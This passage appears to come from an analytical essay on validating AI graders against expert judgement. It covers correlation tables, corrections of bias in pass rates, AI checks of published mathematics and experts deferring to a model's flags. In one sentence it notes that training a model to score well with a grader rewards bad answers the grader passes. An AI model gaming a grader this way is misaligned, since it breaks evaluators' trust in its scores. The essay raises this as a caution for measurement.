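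Claude was also much stricter than the managers, giving an average rating of 3.53 compared with their 4.58. Only 57.5% of its ratings were within one point of the managers' average. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because a grader can rank the advice correctly while rating all of it too low. The low ratings may not matter to a developer who wants to know which of two models gives better advice, but they would give a badly wrong estimate of how much of the advice is good enough to use.

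*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) made a fair comparison between an automated grader and individual people. GPT-5 and 36 participants rated chatbot responses that contained advertising. GPT-5's ratings correlated more closely with the group's average than 29 of the participants' ratings did with the average of the others. The average of two randomly chosen participants correlated with the rest of the group about as well as GPT-5 did. The participants weren't experts, but the method would work equally well with doctors or lawyers.

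Comparing an automated grader with the average of several people's ratings, rather than with each person's ratings, can reverse a result. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five models rated answers in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the requirements of its task, the average correlation was 0.418 between a model and a person and 0.474 between two people. When the models were compared with the average of the three people's ratings, their correlation rose to 0.519. Setting that figure against 0.474 would make the models appear to have overtaken people.

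Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, avoid the problem by comparing one rater with one rater throughout. They graded how well people worked with AI teammates, and found that the kappa between a model and an expert was about equal to the kappa between two education experts. However, the final step of their grader had learned from the same experts' ratings, so the result shows that it can reproduce these two experts' standards, which a third expert might not share.

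### When models agree with each other

Models learn from similar text by similar methods and can share a mistake, so a score on which several models agree is not a reliable substitute for expert judgements, even if it costs less. If five graders all give higher scores to longer answers, they can all rate a long wrong answer above a short correct one. Averaging their scores would only make the bias towards length more consistent.

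The study of Indian languages shows how large the difference between the two kinds of agreement can be.

| Correlation between | Natural language | Invented facts | Meeting the task's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.357 | 0.364 | 0.474 |
| Two models | 0.356 | 0.349 | 0.530 |
| A model and a person | 0.207 | 0.239 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the human level. On the third, where a rater can check the answer against stated requirements, it was 88%. In a separate collection of health advice, where raters chose the better of two answers, models' agreement (kappa) was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that combining more models moved the result towards the models' shared view but no closer to the human view.

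Automated graders can agree more with experts even as they agree less with each other. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five models grade 45 research reports, giving them increasingly detailed instructions. Two experts in each report's subject had also rated it.

| What the graders received | Correlation with experts | Agreement among graders (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall judgement | 0.63 | 0.46 |
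| Broad dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Detailed criteria | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| An expert's notes on the task | 0.73 | 0.55 |

When the graders received the broad dimensions, their judgements moved slightly closer to the experts' and much further from each other's. A developer who chose instructions by how well the graders agreed with each other would have chosen the vague request.

The last stage made by far the largest difference. For each task, an expert had listed the points that an adequate report should cover, and a second expert had checked the list. The graders could then look for omissions they might otherwise have missed. Their correlation with expert judgements was still lower than the correlation between the two experts, which was 0.81. But an expert who writes such a list once can improve the grading of every later report on that task. This may be a better use of the expert's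 time than marking a few more reports.

When experts are divided, agreement among models can also look like a large majority for one side. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked answers to the Thai bar exam and disagreed sharply on three of the 15 marks compared. On those three, nearly every model agreed with the same two examiners, regardless of its size or developer. Only one small model leaned towards the third examiner, on two of the three. The two examiners may well have been right. But if the models have all learned the same way of reading a legal answer, agreement among a dozen of them could be little more evidence than the judgement of one. Three disputed marks are also too few to show which examiner the profession would support.

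Human raters are sometimes less reliable than the automated grader they are used to check. Lay raters often overlooked endorsement, so if Chi and colleagues had validated their graders against lay raters alone, they would have counted many correct detections as errors.

### Correcting a score with 200 expert judgements

A grader doesn't have to match the experts to be useful, because a developer can measure its bias and subtract it. Suppose a grader passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers, and the developer has experts judge a random sample of 200 of them.

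| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 144 | 20 | 164 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

On these 200 answers, the grader passed 82% and the experts passed 74%, so the grader's pass rate is eight points too high. Subtracting eight points from the grader's 80% pass rate on the full set gives a corrected estimate of 72%. This is lower than the experts' 74% because the sampled answers happened to be slightly better than the full set, on which the grader's pass rate was two points lower.

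Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, which works out as

√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*d* − *b*²)/*m* ]

Here *p* is the grader's pass rate on all *n* answers, *m* is the number that experts judged, *d* is the share of those on which grader and experts differ, and *b* is the grader's bias. The grader and the experts differ on 24 of the 200 answers, so *d* is 0.12, and *b* is 0.08. The result is √(0.000016 + 0.000568), or about 2.4 points. The experts' 200 judgements alone have a standard error of 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore narrows from 68–80% to 67–77%, and without the grader the developer would have needed about 330 expert judgements to do as well. (The formula treats the 200 as separate from the 10,000,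 which makes almost no difference here.)

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, so grading another 100,000 answers automatically would hardly help. The developer would need more expert judgements or a grader that agrees with the experts more often. If the grader and the experts differed on about 20% of the sample instead of 12%, the corrected estimate would be no more precise than one based on the experts' judgements alone. GDPval's grader differed from experts about 34% of the time. Ignoring ties, correcting a win rate near 50% with such a grader would usually give a less precise result than leaving the grader out. A weighted version of the method avoids this by relying less on a poor grader, but such a grader then adds little precision.

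The gain also shrinks when there are few expert judgements. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that applies the correction automatically, and demonstrates it on 80 answers from each of three models with 25 human labels for calibration. The software can accurately report how uncertain a result based on so few labels is, but it can't make the result precise. At the rates in the example above, 80 graded answers and 25 expert judgements would give a standard error of 8.1 points, compared with 8.8 for the expert judgements alone.

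The correction assumes that the 200 answers are a random sample of the 10,000. Say half the answers are short facts, where the grader's score is two points too high, and half are long derivations, where it is 14 points too high. The overall score is then eight points too high. If the experts judge only short facts because those are quicker, the developer will subtract two points and report 78% instead of 72%. The confidence interval won't reflect this error, because its formula has no term for a badly chosen sample. The correction also assumes that the experts' verdicts are right, so any error they share will remain in the result.

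The sample can be random and still become out of date. A new version of the model may give worse answers, and then the old eight points no longer apply. A second method allows for this by estimating two rates. In the table, the grader passes 97% of the answers that experts pass (144 of 148) and 38% of those that they fail (20 of 52). If *s* is the first rate and *f* the second, the true pass rate is

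(*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

which gives 71% for the original 10,000 answers, close to the first method's 72%. Now suppose that only half of a new version's answers are good. The grader would pass 68% of them. Subtracting the old eight points gives 60%, while the second method gives the right figure, 50%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected estimate can withstand this kind of change under an assumption about the grader that the paper calls mild and realistic. For the method above, the assumption is that the two rates stay the same. That seems reasonable when the new answers are like the old ones, but much less so after the developer has trained the model to score well with the grader, because training rewards bad answers that the grader passes, and *f* will rise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch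 between the sample and the answers under test can add bias that the paper's own diagnostics wouldn't detect.

The same problem arises when a developer uses one expert sample to correct the scores of several models. Suppose a grader passes 80% of model A's answers and 77% of model B's, but overstates A's pass rate by eight points and B's by three. The true figures are 72% and 74%, so B is better. If the experts judged only A's answers and the developer subtracted eight points from both scores, B would appear to have 69% and would wrongly rank below A. Given how GDPval's grader behaved with OpenAI's own models, it is safer to have experts judge a sample from each model.

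### Mistakes that models find in published mathematics

A grader's score has to be right on average to be useful, but a model that points to a specific mistake can help even if it is often wrong, because someone can check each mistake it reports. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looks for mistakes in published AI research. Mathematicians reported results from their own field in the autumn of 2026.

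In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes checking a few dozen published papers with AI. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. In some cases, a counterexample showed that a published theorem was false. One mistake was in his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain sets incorrectly, although the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier.

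Five correct flags out of five is encouraging, but a model whose flags were right only 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Castillo-Ramirez also points out that he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

*AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, summarises a larger study he carried out with four colleagues. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from mathematics preprints and search for counterexamples.

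| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| Wording leaves a gap, but the intention is clear | 28% | 22% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Major error in a central claim | 6% | 1.5% |

The second row covers cases like the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails only because it allows zero. A specialist would read the theorem as its author intended, without comment. The 6% in the last row is more worrying, since it is about 39 papers whose main claims need reworking. The post says that the researchers' procedure verified each counterexample, but it doesn't say whether people or a model did the verifying, which affects how far readers can trust the 6%.

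Only two major errors were found in the later papers, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. A drop that large would happen by chance about one time in a hundred. Gehrunger thinks it probably happened because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. He also suggests that models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that a model wrote. The first explanation would mean that the papers have improved, and the second that their errors have become harder to find. Mathematicians could distinguish between the two by taking papers that specialists had read closely and comparing the error rates of those written with and without AI.

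Searching for counterexamples also misses faulty proofs of true theorems, since a true theorem has no counterexamples. The mistake in Castillo-Ramirez's own paper seems to have been of this kind, so the study probably undercounts papers with faulty proofs.

These results are useful because a human reviewer can check a flag quickly. Castillo-Ramirez says that if someone tells him a lemma fails for *n* = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Few professions have a check as convenient as a counterexample. If a model flags a treatment plan as unsafe for a patient with kidney disease, the physician may have to read the trials and the patient's records before she can tell whether the model is right.

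### Experts who work with a model

Castillo-Ramirez proposes that journals run an AI check on each submission and have referees examine any concrete objections. When OpenAI built GDPval, it similarly had its models screen each task for problems such as missing files or work that seemed too simple. It told its experts to treat the models' comments as suggestions, and the experts remained responsible for the task. That instruction is sensible, but it doesn't show how people behave when a suggestion is wrong.

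Experiments with planted errors give some evidence of both the benefit and the danger of showing experts a model's suggestions. In the OpenAI study of bugs inserted into code, McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors who had a model's criticism. These contractors caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer that didn't exist, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, however, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. One possible reason for the difference is that contractors can test a reported bug by running the code, while radiologists can check a suggested category only against their own reading of the image.

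Deference to a model can also be hard to notice because the expert may still find more errors than she would alone. Suppose a batch of answers contains 100 errors, of which an expert working alone finds 40 and a model flags 60. If she reads as carefully as before and also checks the flags, and if her misses are independent of the model's, together they find 76. If she checks only the flags, they find at most 60. That is still better than 40, but it leaves out the 40 errors the model missed, including 16 that she would have found herself. The loss is likely to be worse when the model checks answers written by a model from its own family, since the two may have the same blind spots.

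An expert can keep the model's list of errors from influencing her judgement by recording the errors she finds in the answer before she opens the list. This takes longer, so a developer might require it for a random tenth of the answers and let experts start from the model's list on the rest. That tenth would show how many errors the experts still find without help and how many of those the model misses. The developer could also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate the minimum number of errors that both missed.
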